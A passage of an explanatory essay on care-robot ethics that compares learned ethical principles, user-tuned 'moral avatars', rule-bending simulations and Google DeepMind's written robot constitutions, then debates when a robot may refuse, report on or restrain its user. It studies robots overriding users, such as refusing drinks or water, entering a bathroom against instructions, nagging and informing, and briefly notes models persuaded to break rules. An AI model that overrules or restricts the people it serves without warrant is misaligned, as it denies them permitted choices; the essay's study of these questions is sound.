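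The ethicist then added a case in which the patient doesn't respond to the reminder at all. The pill offers only a small benefit, so under the existing scores the robot would leave the patient alone. The ethicist thought the nurse should know, so GenEth added a duty to maximise interaction. The principle got more accurate with each new case, but an ethicist had to think of each case first.

To test GenEth's principles, Anderson and Anderson gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions about medicine reminders, treatment refusals, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists agreed with the system in 123 of 140 answers, or 88 per cent, and a majority agreed with it on every question. However, about 60 per cent of the questions came from cases that GenEth had learned from. One of the ethicists also worked on the project and agreed with the system on every question. Without that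 person, the ethicists agreed with it in 95 of 112 answers, or 85 per cent. They disagreed most about whether a health worker should try again to change a patient's mind, the question the Andersons had started with.

The approach can cover more than pills. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) describe an eldercare robot, both simulated and physical, that uses it to choose among actions such as charging its battery, reminding the user and notifying an overseer.

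### Objections to rule by experts

Misselhorn mainly objects that a handful of ethicists decide what matters in somebody else's life. It is not clear how many experts the robot's makers should ask, or what makes someone an expert in ethics. Misselhorn draws on the political philosopher John Rawls, who argued that reasonable people disagree about moral questions because the evidence is complex, moral concepts are vague, and people with different life experiences weigh the same considerations differently. Misselhorn concludes that people have a right to make their own moral decisions. This right is especially strong when a decision mainly affects the person being cared for. A robot that applies the experts' weights to everyone is paternalistic even if the experts are wise.

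Misselhorn also thinks that three duties are too few. They combine physical health with mental wellbeing and don't clearly cover dignity, play or privacy. Once the system has learned its rule, it applies that rule in the same way to a user who is terrified of another stroke and to one who would rather accept the risk.

The Andersons would let machines act alone only where there is a consensus, and they expect people to agree more readily about how machines should treat humans than about how humans should treat each other. That is plausible for a rule that a robot must not hit anyone, but less so when someone refuses medicine, because the dispute is then about how much risk a person may take with her own body.

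Hooker and Kim have a different worry about the experts, which is that intuitions are unreliable. Irrelevant details of a situation can sway them, and Hooker and Kim suspect that professional ethicists' intuitions are no better. They admit that the research they cite compares ethicists' beliefs with their behaviour and doesn't test their intuitions directly. They also think a robot may have to act when the experts disagree, since doing nothing is a choice too.

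They also object to giving autonomy a number. Imagine a company could benefit 10,000 shareholders by sending an innocent manager to prison. To rule this out, the score for violating the manager's autonomy would have to be about −10,001, whereas with one shareholder −2 would be enough. The manager's autonomy surely doesn't depend on how many people would gain from ignoring it. This problem matters less for a robot with one user than for one in a care home, where a quiet night for 20 residents might outweigh one resident's wish to walk about.

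Hooker and Kim would derive rules from the reasons for actions. A person who decides to cross the road "as soon as no cars are coming" has a conditional plan. Pulling her back when the road is clear interferes with that plan, but pulling her back from a car she hasn't seen does not, because she never planned to cross in front of a car. Likewise, a user can agree beforehand that the robot may step in under certain conditions. This approach defines autonomy more clearly than a score does, but the robot has to know the user's plan, and people rarely tell a robot what they plan to do.

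Another alternative to asking experts is to ask everyone. According to the Andersons' early GenEth paper, Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki explored whether statistics about ethical intuitions, drawn from the whole web, could help make household robots safe. The Andersons have since tried giving public opinion some weight. Misselhorn replies that this only adds the majority's view to the experts', and that the user may disagree with both.

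### The moral avatar

Misselhorn proposes a hybrid robot that acts as a "moral avatar", an extension of its user's moral character. The robot would have a fixed list of values taken from Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen's capabilities approach, an account of what people need to be able to do and be to flourish. The list includes life, bodily health and the chance to form one's own idea of a good life. Interviews or focus groups with people who need care would make it more specific.

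The weights come from the individual user. During set-up, the robot presents scenarios in which values conflict and asks the user to choose. For example, it asks how soon and how insistently it should step in if the user hasn't moved for a while, and whether it should record her medical condition all the time and send it to a hospital. A user who worries about her health may agree to both the recording and the sending. One who cares more about privacy may not want the robot connected to the internet at all. The robot works out from the answers how the user ranks the values and applies this ranking to new situations.

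The user, who must be free of cognitive impairment, can override the robot's decisions or assess them afterwards. The robot then adjusts its model of her values, which may change as she ages. It regularly reports whether it is working properly and turns itself off if a fault makes it unsafe.

Misselhorn considers several objections. Followers of Kant might say that people who hand over moral decisions give up part of their autonomy and dignity. Misselhorn replies that the robot decides only when users cannot, and that answering the scenarios exercises their moral judgement. But if the robot decides only when users cannot, constant correction is less of a safeguard than it sounds, because a woman who has fainted can't tell the robot that it has misjudged her.

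A second objection is that a remote-controlled robot would leave the user with more autonomy. Misselhorn replies that such a robot could not remind the user to take a pill they were about to forget. Other critics say that care always involves dependence and vulnerability, so autonomy is the wrong ideal. Misselhorn thinks it would be patronising to tell people in need of care that their wish to run their own lives is based on a misunderstanding.

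People may not behave as their answers to imaginary scenarios suggest. Someone who chose privacy may feel differently months later, after a fall leaves her on the bathroom floor all night. The set-up could also take a long time, and Misselhorn admits that it is somewhat cumbersome. The robot could instead work out the user's values by watching her, but this might violate her privacy before the robot had learned that she valued it.

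*Human Autonomy as a Design Principle for Socially Assistive Robots* (Wilson, 2022) describes Assist, software designed to help a user with a task while doing as little as possible. It uses her speech and gaze to place her on a five-step scale, from working happily to asking the robot for information. If she looks back and forth between the robot and the task, for example, she may want confirmation that she has done it right. The software matches its help to her place on the scale, from encouragement through hints to direct instructions and gestures. It also treats her preferences as constraints on its plans and explains its suggestions. This approach respects autonomy without weighing duties, but Wilson says there is still no established way to measure whether such a design supports the user's autonomy.

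### Bending a rule at the bathroom door

Some designers keep fixed rules but let the robot break them occasionally. When people in organisations deliberately break a rule for somebody's benefit, researchers call it pro-social rule bending. *Implementing Pro-social Rule Bending in an Elder-care Robot Environment* (Ramanayake and Nallur, 2023) tries this out in a computer simulation.

An older person lives alone with a robot that follows them and records their daily activities. The resident goes into the bathroom and tells the robot not to follow. After a while, the robot has to choose whether to stay outside, go in, or leave to charge its battery. Going in would disobey the resident, but staying out could leave them lying hurt on the floor.

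Ramanayake and Nallur compared three robots on a 13-by-13 grid. The first only followed rules, including one never to enter a room the resident had forbidden. The second was utilitarian and combined scores for autonomy, wellbeing and the robot's own availability. The wellbeing score fell the longer the resident was out of sight. The third started with the same rules as the first but also had a collection of example cases that an experienced elder-care practitioner had checked. It looked up the three most similar cases and broke a rule only if both those cases and its "character" supported doing so. The researchers set that character to give wellbeing a priority of 9, and autonomy and availability 3 each.

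Each step of the simulation stood for 30 seconds. An average bathroom visit took 20 steps, with a standard deviation of 10.

| Situation | Rule-following robot | Utilitarian robot | Rule-bending robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 10-minute visit | stays out | stays out | stays out |
| Resident never comes out | stays out | goes in at step 271 | goes in at step 43 |
| Harmless 20-minute visit | stays out | stays out | goes in at step 43 |
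| Robot's battery is low | charges at step 26 | charges at step 1, then goes back and forth | charges at step 26, then looks for the resident |
| Resident has had emergencies before | stays out | goes in at step 82 | goes in at step 23 |

The rule-bending robot did best when the resident never came out. It went in about 21 minutes into the run, whereas the utilitarian robot took more than two hours and the rule-following robot would have waited forever. But the rule-bending robot also walked in on a resident who was merely slow, and Ramanayake and Nallur accept that it did worse than the others in that case.

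The case with previous emergencies is harder to interpret. Ramanayake and Nallur count it as a success. As they describe it, though, the resident was on an ordinary ten-minute visit, so the robot intruded on someone who was fine. (The utilitarian robot's time doesn't fit this description either, because such a visit would have been over long before step 82.)

They also say that rule bending upholds values such as autonomy better. In these runs, however, the robot entered the bathroom against the resident's own instruction, for the sake of wellbeing, which the researchers had told it to rank three times as high. The rule-following robot was also a weak comparison, because its designers had deliberately left its rules incomplete. A rule that let it go in after 20 minutes would have saved the resident who never came out, and would have intruded on the slow one about as much as the rule-bending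 robot did. None of the robots could first knock and ask if everything was all right, as a tactful carer would.

### Rules in plain English

Roboticists who were asked in 2009 about building Asimov's laws into robots objected that the laws "are in English – how the heck do you program that?" Many new robots now take their directions from a language model, or from a vision-language model that can also interpret images. Designers can give such a model written rules, so programmers no longer have to translate them into code.

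In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind call a set of these rules a robot constitution. The model receives this text before its other instructions. The researchers use the term semantic safety for common-sense precautions that are too numerous to write out in full. For example, a robot should not put a soft toy on a hot stove or serve peanuts to somebody with a nut allergy.

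To check an instruction, the model receives the constitution, a picture, a description of the situation and the instruction, and outputs whether the instruction breaks a rule. In one example, a robot chef is told to leave the kitchen with the stove on. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro classifies this as a violation because of the fire risk, recommends turning off the stove first, and cites the second rule in its constitution, which is about hazards. That constitution has 384 rules, going by its file name.

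Sermanet and colleagues generate a robot's constitution from data rather than writing it by hand. They start with an ordinary picture from a home or office. A model suggests a way to make the scene more dangerous, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw, and an image generator adds it. The model then generates several situations for the picture, because a chainsaw might be acceptable for a demolition robot but not for a robot butler clearing the table. For each situation, it lists good and bad instructions and writes rules against the bad ones. The researchers also generate questions from hospital reports of injuries. In one question, a 68-year-old woman wants something from the top shelf of her closet and is about to fetch a chair to stand on.

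The same process produces the ASIMOV benchmark, a set of questions about whether an instruction is undesirable. The test set contains 2,273 actions or instructions, and people voted on the answers to 1,140 questions. The researchers also use software to amend the constitutions, which adds nuance and tends to make the rules more general. Amending one generated constitution raised agreement with people's judgements from 68.7 to 80.6 per cent. The best generated constitution reached 84.3 per cent, higher than human-written constitutions or no constitution.

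These scores measure how often a model and the human voters give the same verdict on a described or pictured situation, not how often a robot hurts anyone. With a score of 84.3 per cent, the model disagrees with people on about one question in six. Some of those disagreements may be harmless, since Sermanet and colleagues accept that what counts as desirable varies from person to person. This variation is also a limitation for care. Most people would probably agree that a woman of 68 shouldn't stand on the very edge of a chair, but that agreement doesn't show whether a robot should warn her, fetch the box itself or refuse to bring the chair. When a robot may overrule her is a separate question.

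Sermanet and colleagues found that a short, general constitution relies more on the underlying model being well-intended, while a long, detailed one holds up better if somebody has tampered with the model. They don't recommend one constitution for all robots, because laws, cultures and organisations differ. In a private home, the constitution could include the user's nut allergy, or her wish that her daughter be told about a missed heart tablet but not a missed vitamin pill.

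Google DeepMind has since extended the tests. An upgraded ASIMOV benchmark released with Gemini Robotics 1.5 covered physical constraints as well as semantic safety, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google Introduces Gemini Robotics 1.5 for Safer, Smarter Robots*. Google DeepMind (2026) introduced ASIMOV-Agentic with Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026. In Gemini Robotics 2, one model reasons about the task and calls on another to move the robot. The benchmark measures whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe calls, can predict if a task is possible, and asks a human for help when uncertain. Asking for help is particularly relevant to care, for instance when a user's refusal is unclear.

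Google DeepMind doesn't rely on written rules alone. *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the company's semantic, physical and operational safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. The *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card* also recommends combining the model that moves the robot with a reasoning model that identifies hazards and separate low-level controllers that prevent collisions and limit force. If the reasoning model misjudges a situation, the controllers should still keep the arm from pushing too hard.

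### How the old and new methods compare

Written constitutions cover far more situations than the Andersons' principles. EthEl deals only with medicine, and a person has to tell it how harmful a missed dose would be. A robot with a vision-language model can apply a rule about hazards to a stove, a wet floor or a toddler even if nobody has entered those cases. The moral avatar is also meant to cover most of daily life, but its designers would first have to work out how a robot could recognise values such as privacy in a real living room.

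The Andersons' robots are more predictable. The scales in the reminder principle allow 5 harm differences, 9 benefit differences and 5 autonomy differences, or 225 combinations. A designer could check all of them in an afternoon and would find the odd ties described above. Nobody can check every situation that a constitution might have to cover, and a few thousand test questions are only a sample. The model that applies the constitution also changes. In April, Google DeepMind (2026) described a reasoning model based on Gemini 3.0 Flash. In July, it published a model card for the successor, which was based on Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google DeepMind, 2026). A new model may interpret the same sentence differently, so a care provider would have to test its rules again after every update. Language models can also invent facts, and people can persuade them to break their rules.

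It is less clear which method is more transparent. A daughter can read "tell the nurse if she refuses her heart tablet" and object to it, while "benefit difference at least 3" will mean nothing to her. Sermanet and colleagues see the main attraction of constitutions as being that the rules are easy to read and change. But when something goes wrong, an investigator can more easily trace a decision made with the Andersons' method back to the principle and the cases behind it. A language model can also give a reason and cite a rule, but that explanation is more text from the same model and may not reflect what produced the decision. Even with the Andersons' method, the investigator would have to ask the doctor why the pill got a 2 for benefit.

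For a task as narrow as medicine reminders, a designer could combine a language model with fixed rules. The model is good at understanding a user who says she doesn't want the white one because she had it at lunch. It could pass on what she said, and the robot could then follow a short fixed rule, agreed between her, her doctor and her family, to determine whether to ring the nurse. The robot could still misunderstand her, but everyone would know what it would do once it had understood.

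## When may a robot refuse or overrule its user for the user's own good?

A user who skips a pill, asks for whisky or sets off on a steep walk is mainly risking her own health. A robot that disagrees with her can try to persuade her, refuse to help, tell somebody else or physically stop her. If she refuses a pill, the robot has no request to turn down, so it can only persuade, report or use force. If she wants whisky and can't reach the bottle herself, the robot can keep her from drinking it by refusing to bring it. Refusing to help with the walk may not stop her, because she can go without the robot.

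### The right to take risks

Isaac Asimov's fictional robots would have tried to keep her at home, because the first of his three laws forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. The second law requires robots to obey people and the third requires them to protect themselves, but the first overrides both.

Sorell thinks this suits a robot whose main job is to keep an old person safe. But many care robots are meant to help people run their own lives for longer. Falls are common after 65, and a woman may reasonably prefer living with the after-effects of a fall to being watched and kept away from all danger. A robot that let her take the steep walk would break the first law, and Sorell concludes that the law is at fault. As long as only minor injury results, he says, respecting her decision means neither preventing the walk nor telling anyone about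 it.

Sorell and Draper build this into a framework of six values: autonomy, independence, enablement (having the means to carry out one's choices), safety, privacy and social connectedness. Autonomy normally takes priority when they conflict. If a woman would rather be bruised for a week than stay in her chair, the robot should let her get up, and she should be able to turn off its prompts to use a walking frame. If a bath overflows, the robot may cut off the water, but it should then ask her, not an outsider, what to do next.

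Sorell and Draper make an exception for threats to life. Their example, borrowed from the robot ethicists Amanda and Noel Sharkey, is a user who tells a lifting robot to drop them from a high balcony. Sorell and Draper would program the robot to refuse because, although the user might be competent to make the request, the robot would normally have no way of telling.

That reason applies too broadly, since the robot can't tell whether a request for whisky is competent either. The cases differ in how much harm a wrong guess could do. The user will probably get over one drink too many, but nobody can undo a fall from a balcony. A more general version of their rule would be that the worse and less reversible the harm, the surer the robot must be that the user means it. Refusing a pill often falls between these cases. If one missed dose does little damage but ten do a lot, the robot can accept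 one refusal and still treat a week of refusals as a reason to act.

### Why a robot's paternalism may be worse than a person's

Some philosophers would restrict the robot further. Liedo (2024), in *Navigating autonomy, privacy, and ageism in robot home care with aged users*, discusses ROB-IN, a Spanish project to develop a robot that fetches things, leads exercises and collects health information in the homes of competent older people. Liedo writes in the abstract that such robots should never act paternalistically, but concludes only that they should not do so without human supervision. A robot may take part in a person's paternalistic act, but that act then needs its own justification.

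One of Liedo's arguments comes from the philosopher Tsung-Hsing Ho. A parent may forbid a child to eat more sweets, but a stranger who gave the same order would be overstepping, even if the advice were good. On Ho's view, paternalism requires the right kind of relationship, which a robot can't have with its user. So even if ROB-IN knows better than its user that she should avoid salt, it has no standing to keep it from her.

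The robot may not need standing of its own. If her doctor set the salt limit after talking to her, the robot is arguably carrying out the doctor's wishes, and the doctor does have a relationship with her. Ho's argument is stronger against limits that a manufacturer wrote for people it has never met.

Liedo also argues that a robot needn't handle conflicts between wellbeing and autonomy, because the user will still have relatives and health workers who can. This works for a conflict over salt, which can wait a few days, but less well for a user who is lying on the floor at three in the morning and may need help before any of those people can respond.

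The engineer and philosopher Jason Millar (2016), in *An Ethics Evaluation Tool for Automating Ethical Decision-Making*, calls a device that settles a hard moral question for its user a moral proxy. A question is hard, in his sense, when each option is better in some respects and none is clearly better overall. Well into the twentieth century, doctors commonly acted as proxies, deciding for patients without asking what they wanted, but medicine has since rejected the practice. Millar argues that designers revive it when their robot imposes an answer to a hard question without the user's input.

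His example is Mia, a 43-year-old alcoholic who has broken her pelvis and an arm. She rents a robot called C-bot so she can leave hospital early. Within a week she is asking it for more and more alcohol. One afternoon it tells her it has cut her off for her own safety, though nobody has asked her about a limit.

Millar accepts some paternalism. A patient who consents to a course of treatment in intensive care leaves many details to the nurse, who can give various drugs without asking each time. If the treatment changes, somebody has to ask for consent again. By the same standard, C-bot may choose when to bring the pills that Mia has agreed to take, but it may not decide how much she drinks.

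He then works through her case as a design team might. The refusal could reduce her risk of another fall and protect the manufacturer from a lawsuit, but it also causes frustration and possibly withdrawal symptoms. A home nurse would advise her to drink less but would not normally ration her drinks. Millar concludes that Mia should set the limit herself, with or without expert advice. To limit the company's liability, he would let C-bot give her a task about as demanding as getting up to fetch a drink and refuse to serve her if she fails, since even without her injury she might at some point have been too drunk to reach the kitchen.

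The test is ingenious, but it depends on Mia having been able to walk to the kitchen before her accident, so it doesn't help with a user who has never been able to walk. Since alcohol may affect Mia's judgement, it would make sense to ask her about the limit in the morning, when she is sober, and hold her to her answer until the next day.

### Limiting autonomy now to protect it later

Jenkins and Draper (2015), in *Care, Monitoring, and Companionship*, conclude that limiting older people's autonomy in the short term can be acceptable if it protects their autonomy in the longer term. They discuss a fictional user, Louis, who is 75, falls about once a week and won't let his robot tell his family. After one fall he lies on the floor for several hours, develops a bladder infection and spends days in bed. An alert would have overridden his wishes once, but it might have spared him several days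 of being able to do very little for himself.

However, nearly all health advice protects later autonomy in some way. Giving up whisky and salt might add years of active life, so without some limit this argument would justify the regime that Sorell objects to. The argument is most convincing when the danger is close, the likely loss is large and the interference is brief. A call for help after a fall meets those conditions, but a ban on whisky could last for the rest of the user's life and protect her from an illness she might never get.

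Jenkins and Draper also want designers to consider carers' interests, since Louis's daughters-in-law had to take turns looking after him. That is fair, but it concerns the carers' good rather than the user's, and confusing the two lets a family present its own convenience as the user's good. Some of the professional carers they quote suspected that Louis's children might want to stop him from gambling online because he was spending their inheritance.

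### Persuading

The fullest evidence about what users and carers want comes from ACCOMPANY, a European project that adapted the Care-O-bot for older people's homes. Researchers held 21 focus groups in the Netherlands, the UK and France, with separate groups for older people, informal carers such as relatives, and professional carers. *Can a service robot which supports independent living of older people disobey* (Bedaf, Draper and colleagues, 2016) reports 122 participants (55 older people, 30 informal carers and 37 professional carers). *Ethical values and social care robots for older people* (Draper and Sorell, 2016) reports 123 and covers all four scenarios the groups discussed.

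| Fictional user | What the robot does or might do | What participants tended to favour |
|---|---|---|
| Marie, 78, has leg ulcers and should move more | prompts her to walk, and might refuse to fetch her water | reminders, but no refusal |
| Frank, 89, has one friend left | encourages him to join an online fishing forum | coaxing him to try it, then accepting his answer |
| Nina, 70, has been rude since her stroke | withholds help until she says please | leaving her character alone |
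| Louis, 75, falls often and plays poker online | might alert his family and block the poker site | an alert if he can't get up; views on the poker differed |

Jenkins and Draper used the same groups, so these three papers are one body of evidence. Sorell and Draper had already published their framework when they helped write the scenarios and code the transcripts. They accept that designing the scenarios around the framework's values almost certainly biased the results. Most participants already knew the project, and 79 per cent were women.

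Participants were happy for somebody to persuade Marie but doubted that a robot could. A human carer asks why she doesn't want to get up, explains, offers to wait until her programme has finished, and eventually gives in. A robot can repeat itself all day, which one older participant in Birmingham called "nagging" and compared to Big Brother. Draper and Sorell conclude that a persuasive robot may be preferable to a persistent one, because persistence can wear a person down until she complies.

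They also warn against a cheerful "let's do it together". If a woman stays at home because she is afraid of tripping in the park, offering her an arm addresses that fear. But if she simply dislikes walking in the rain, offering to get wet with her treats her like a child.

Persuasion fits best with all the arguments so far, provided that the robot listens to the user's answer and the user can make it stop. If she misses a pill, the robot might remind her once, ask why she doesn't want it, and remind her again later.

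### Refusing

Marie's nurse wants her to walk to the kitchen and let the robot carry the drink back. The focus groups discussed whether the robot should refuse to bring her water unless she came along. Most of the older people said that the user should stay in control, and several said that other people's disapproval of a decision was no reason for a robot to override it. Some participants worried that Marie would go without water and become dehydrated. Bedaf and colleagues conclude that the robot would eventually have to give in.

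If so, refusing won't work for long. Once Marie learns that the robot always gives in, she only has to wait. A robot that doesn't give in is dangerous. Bedaf and colleagues acknowledge that obedience also has a drawback, since a robot that does everything for Marie may erode the abilities she still has.

The same older participants also said that people who accept a robot should put up with what it does. "You have chosen yourself to have that thing in your house," one Dutch participant said. These views are compatible if the user agrees beforehand to what the robot may refuse. Sorell and Draper would allow a robot to withhold help with things the user could reasonably do herself, and they suggest that how hard it may push her may depend on what she agreed to when it arrived. Draper and Sorell would add trial periods with and without the robot, and a conversation if she stops cooperating.

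Such an agreement counts only to the extent that the user chose freely. One participant in Hertfordshire assumed that Marie had freely chosen her robot and that nobody had told her to take it or go into care, but real users may well be told that. The review *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (2025) quotes warnings that relatives may pressure a competent person into having a robot to save their own time, and that whoever explains the robot can choose what to leave out. A user who agreed to a limit on her drinking should also be able to change her mind later, at least when she is sober.

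Whether a robot should refuse may also depend on who owns it. In the poll about Emma and her whisky, many more people wanted the robot to obey her if she owned it. Robohub reports the same pattern for Jack, a severely obese 42-year-old who has had a stroke and asks his robot for junk food. Almost half of those who thought the robot should always obey a patient who owned it said it should never obey the patient if it belonged to someone else. Yet when the pollsters asked directly whether ownership should matter, respondents split evenly.

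Their hesitation is understandable. A hospital that lends Emma a robot can reasonably set conditions and take it back if she breaks them. But owning the robot doesn't give the hospital authority over her drinking, just as owning a kitchen doesn't let a landlord decide what the tenant eats. One respondent suggested that the robot should refuse once or twice and then obey, which would make the refusal a form of persuasion.

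### Telling someone else

The focus groups gave less weight to the user's wishes after a fall. The predominant view in every group was that Louis's robot should call for help even if he had told it not to. Participants would give him time to get up first (one Dutch professional suggested ten minutes) and perhaps let him choose whom the robot called, but most would not let him turn the alert off altogether.

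This goes against a strict reading of Sorell's rule about not informing others, although a man who can't get up may have more than a minor injury. Sorell and Draper had already accepted that a robot should sometimes report a fall against the user's wishes. After the focus groups, they wrote that safety might matter more than they had supposed. They would also let a robot raise the alarm when missed medicine becomes dangerous. But unless Marie consents, they would not let her nurse search the robot's records to find out whether she had lied about walking, because patients without robots can lie to their nurses too.

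An online survey of Americans asked about reporting in more detail. The researchers described a patient called Annie who refuses her medicine and will therefore develop one of eight non-fatal conditions, rated from 0.003 to 0.778 on a scale where 0 is full health and 1 is as bad as death. For each condition, respondents chose which of 12 actions a robot might take. Six actions affected Annie's privacy, such as telling her doctor, and six affected her autonomy, from asking her again to restraining her. The researchers kept responses from 223 of the 304 people who completed the survey, and the median age of those 223 was 34.

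For about half of the combinations of action and condition, more than 75 per cent of respondents agreed on whether the action was acceptable. The researchers drew five rules from the answers:

- The robot should always ask Annie again.
- It should never restrain her.
- If the refusal will lead to acute schizophrenia, it should always take some action.
- If the condition is severe, it should record the refusal and tell her doctor or someone she trusts.
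- If the condition is less severe, it should never restrict her autonomy.

The respondents disagreed about whether the less severe conditions justify minor breaches of privacy, and whether the worst ones justify restricting Annie's autonomy. A designer would probably most want guidance on those cases. The rules also make the Andersons' reminder look fairly good, since it too reports a refusal when enough is at stake.

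These answers show only what a fairly young sample would accept for somebody else, not what Annie would accept, and a majority can't consent for her. Millar makes a similar point about a self-driving car that must choose between killing its passenger and killing a child. He says designers would have no moral authority to impose one outcome on everyone, even if 99 per cent of users preferred it.

Calling for help is also different from informing on someone. A robot that calls an ambulance for a man who can't get up threatens nobody. A University of Oxford ethics blog describes a smartwatch that warns a person going to the kitchen for a glass of wine to put it back and go to bed, or it will tell their family and doctor. The post then asks whether readers would feel differently if the person were eighty. The warning uses reporting as a threat, so the arguments against coercion apply to it almost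 as strongly as to a locked drinks cabinet.

### Physically stopping the user

Respondents to the Annie survey rejected restraint for every condition they considered, though none would have killed her. *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* quotes the Sharkeys' warning that restraining people to avoid harm could be a slippery slope to "authoritarian robotics". Ho's argument about relationships is also strongest when applied to restraint. Many people would forgive a daughter for blocking the front door when it was icy outside, but they might not forgive a robot for doing the same.

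Protecting a user's later autonomy could in principle justify brief force to prevent a lasting disability. But the robot would have to seize a frail person who was probably pulling away, so it could easily cause the injury it was trying to prevent.

Force can also be subtler. Louis's daughters-in-law take away his walking sticks so that he has to use a frame. Some participants accepted this because he could still get about, while others thought a doctor should decide. Some also imagined Marie's robot turning off the television or standing in front of it until she raised her leg, and they disliked the idea even though the leg needed raising.

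A robot that puts out an arm because the user hasn't noticed a step is helping her walk without falling, as she intended, rather than overruling her. If she has seen the step and wants to try it anyway, the robot should offer the arm and let her choose whether to take it.

### When the robot is someone's arms

The case against refusing is stronger if the user has no other way to act. A carer who won't hold a cigarette for a man who can't use his hands may be following her conscience or protecting her lungs, but a robot has neither reason to refuse. Draper and Sorell argue more generally that robots have no autonomy to weigh against the user's, and some of their participants disliked the thought of a mere machine going against a person's wishes. The man can also argue with a carer or wait for the next one, whereas a robot whose software forbids it will refuse every time he asks.

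A robot's refusal may be easier to bear in other ways, since it needn't come with a lecture and the robot won't secretly think less of the user. But the people behind the robot have interests of their own. A manufacturer may fear a lawsuit, for example, which is a poor reason to overrule the user.

In *The Problem of Ableist Paternalism in Assistive Robotics*, Ghosh, Liedo and Riek (2024) offer a framework for identifying how robots can treat disabled people paternalistically, and plan to turn it into a checklist for designers. One simple check would be whether anything would stop a non-disabled adult from doing the same thing themselves at home. If nothing would, the robot should do it. By this standard, it should hold the user's cigarette, pour a fourth drink and bring cake that the doctor advised against. Unlike Millar's test for Mia, this check doesn't depend on what the user could do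 before.

Orders that could kill the user are a difficult case for the check. Sorell and Draper's reason for refusing at the balcony also applies to a robot arm, so the arm would give its user less freedom than hands would. Whether that is fair depends on whether the arm is more like a helper or a limb, since people expect a human helper, but not a limb, to refuse to take part in a suicide. For ordinary risks, it seems better to treat the arm as a limb. With lethal risks, nobody can undo a mistake. That is a strong reason to treat the arm as a helper, even though this leaves the disabled user with less control than other people have.

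### Dementia and the judgement of competence

Nearly all of this assumes a competent user. The ACCOMPANY researchers excluded older people with cognitive decline. The informal carers in their groups thought it less important to let cognitively impaired people make their own decisions, and some professionals made a similar distinction. Liedo says that someone who loses capacity would no longer be a suitable user for a robot like ROB-IN. But if the robot were taken away then, the user would lose a familiar helper when they need more help.

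Dementia weakens the main reason for a robot to obey its user. If a woman doesn't understand what her heart pill is for, her refusal isn't a decision to accept the risk. The robot then has more reason to coax her and to tell the nurse. Her feelings still count, though. She may hate the taste of the pill or enjoy a small whisky as much as she ever did. Force may frighten her even more, because she may not understand why a machine is holding her.

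Somebody has to decide whether her refusal is competent, and the robot is badly placed to do so, as Sorell and Draper point out about the balcony. It could notice that she has asked the same question five times in an hour, but tiredness or poor hearing might explain that. It also can't treat a risky order as evidence of confusion, because then any request for whisky would count against a person's competence. To stop people from making the same mistake, England's Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that adults can decide for themselves and does not treat an unwise decision as proof that they can't.

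Relatives know her better, but some have an interest in the answer. Care staff may be too cautious because others may blame them if something goes wrong. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025) reports that everyone consulted, including residents and caregivers, put residents' autonomy ahead of care. But some caregivers had doubts about residents going back to their rooms on their own, and one said that "safety comes first" in such a case. A doctor can assess her properly but will rarely be in the room when she refuses the pill, and she may understand more at ten in the morning than at six in the evening.

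A clinician could assess in advance, with the user and people who know her, which decisions she can no longer make. The robot would obey her on everything else. If she could no longer decide about the heart pill and refused it, the robot could ask again later and then ring the nurse. The assessment would need a review date, since dementia progresses and some confusion is temporary.

Even asking again needs a limit. A woman with dementia may refuse a pill at nine and at ten, then accept it at eleven because she has forgotten the earlier conversations. If the robot keeps asking until she agrees, she will nearly always end up taking the pill, and the robot's records will show that she took it willingly. Her carers should therefore decide beforehand how many times it may ask.

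## Can built-in rules keep a robot from being used to harm people?

If a user tells her care robot to take a neighbour's walking stick, she puts someone else at risk, so her right to take risks with her own body doesn't settle whether the robot should obey. The robot should refuse if this is theft, but it may not be able to tell theft from borrowing.

Other people can also use the robot against her. A visitor could order it to take away her walking stick to keep her in her chair. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Winkle and Mulvihill on how abusers could use robots at home. An abuser might watch or act on a victim through the robot, or damage it because the victim is fond of it. The Beijing daughter who looks in on her mother through a phone app presumably means well, but a controlling relative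 could use the same app.

A manufacturer can use a care robot against its user and the people around her. The roboticists Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz (2017) warn in *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us “No”*, published in Scientific American, that a company could exploit a person's attachment to a robot to sell them things. The company could also use the robot to record visitors without their consent.

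A rule about other people's property limits what the user can do with the robot, and a rule about who may give orders keeps visitors from using it against her. Neither rule offers much protection against a manufacturer that can change both in a software update.

### Checking an order before obeying it

Briggs and Scheutz think robots need to be able to say no, mainly because people give careless, confused or dishonest orders. They wrote a checklist and programmed it into a Nao, the small humanoid that the Andersons also used. Before obeying, the robot checks:

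1. whether it knows how to do the task
2. whether it is physically able to do it
3. whether it can do it right now
4. whether its role, or its relationship to the speaker, obliges it to do it
5. whether the task would violate an ethical or other norm, or damage the robot needlessly

In one of their examples, a robot goes to the park with an elderly woman. She dozes off on a bench, and a prankster tells the robot to buy him a pizza. A robot that has to obey everybody leaves her alone. A robot with the checklist may well know how to buy a pizza and be able to get to the shop, but it is busy looking after her, so the order could fail the check on timing. Even if its programmers forgot to rank her care above errands, the order fails the fourth check because the robot has no obligation to the prankster. The robot can also use the failed check to explain its refusal, and saying that it is looking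 after someone is more useful than just saying that it can't.

The fourth check is harder to get right than the pizza example suggests. A robot that obeys only its user will ignore a passer-by who shouts that the user has stopped breathing and tells it to call an ambulance. *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'* (Briggs, Williams and colleagues, 2021) describes a care home resident who asks a robot to come and help in their room. The robot's job is to stay in the common area, and the paper counts going with the resident as a mistake. But a robot that declined might ignore somebody who was ill. It would do better to ask what was wrong and fetch a member of staff. Anyone should be able to get the robot's help for a person in danger, even though only a few people should be able to send it on errands.

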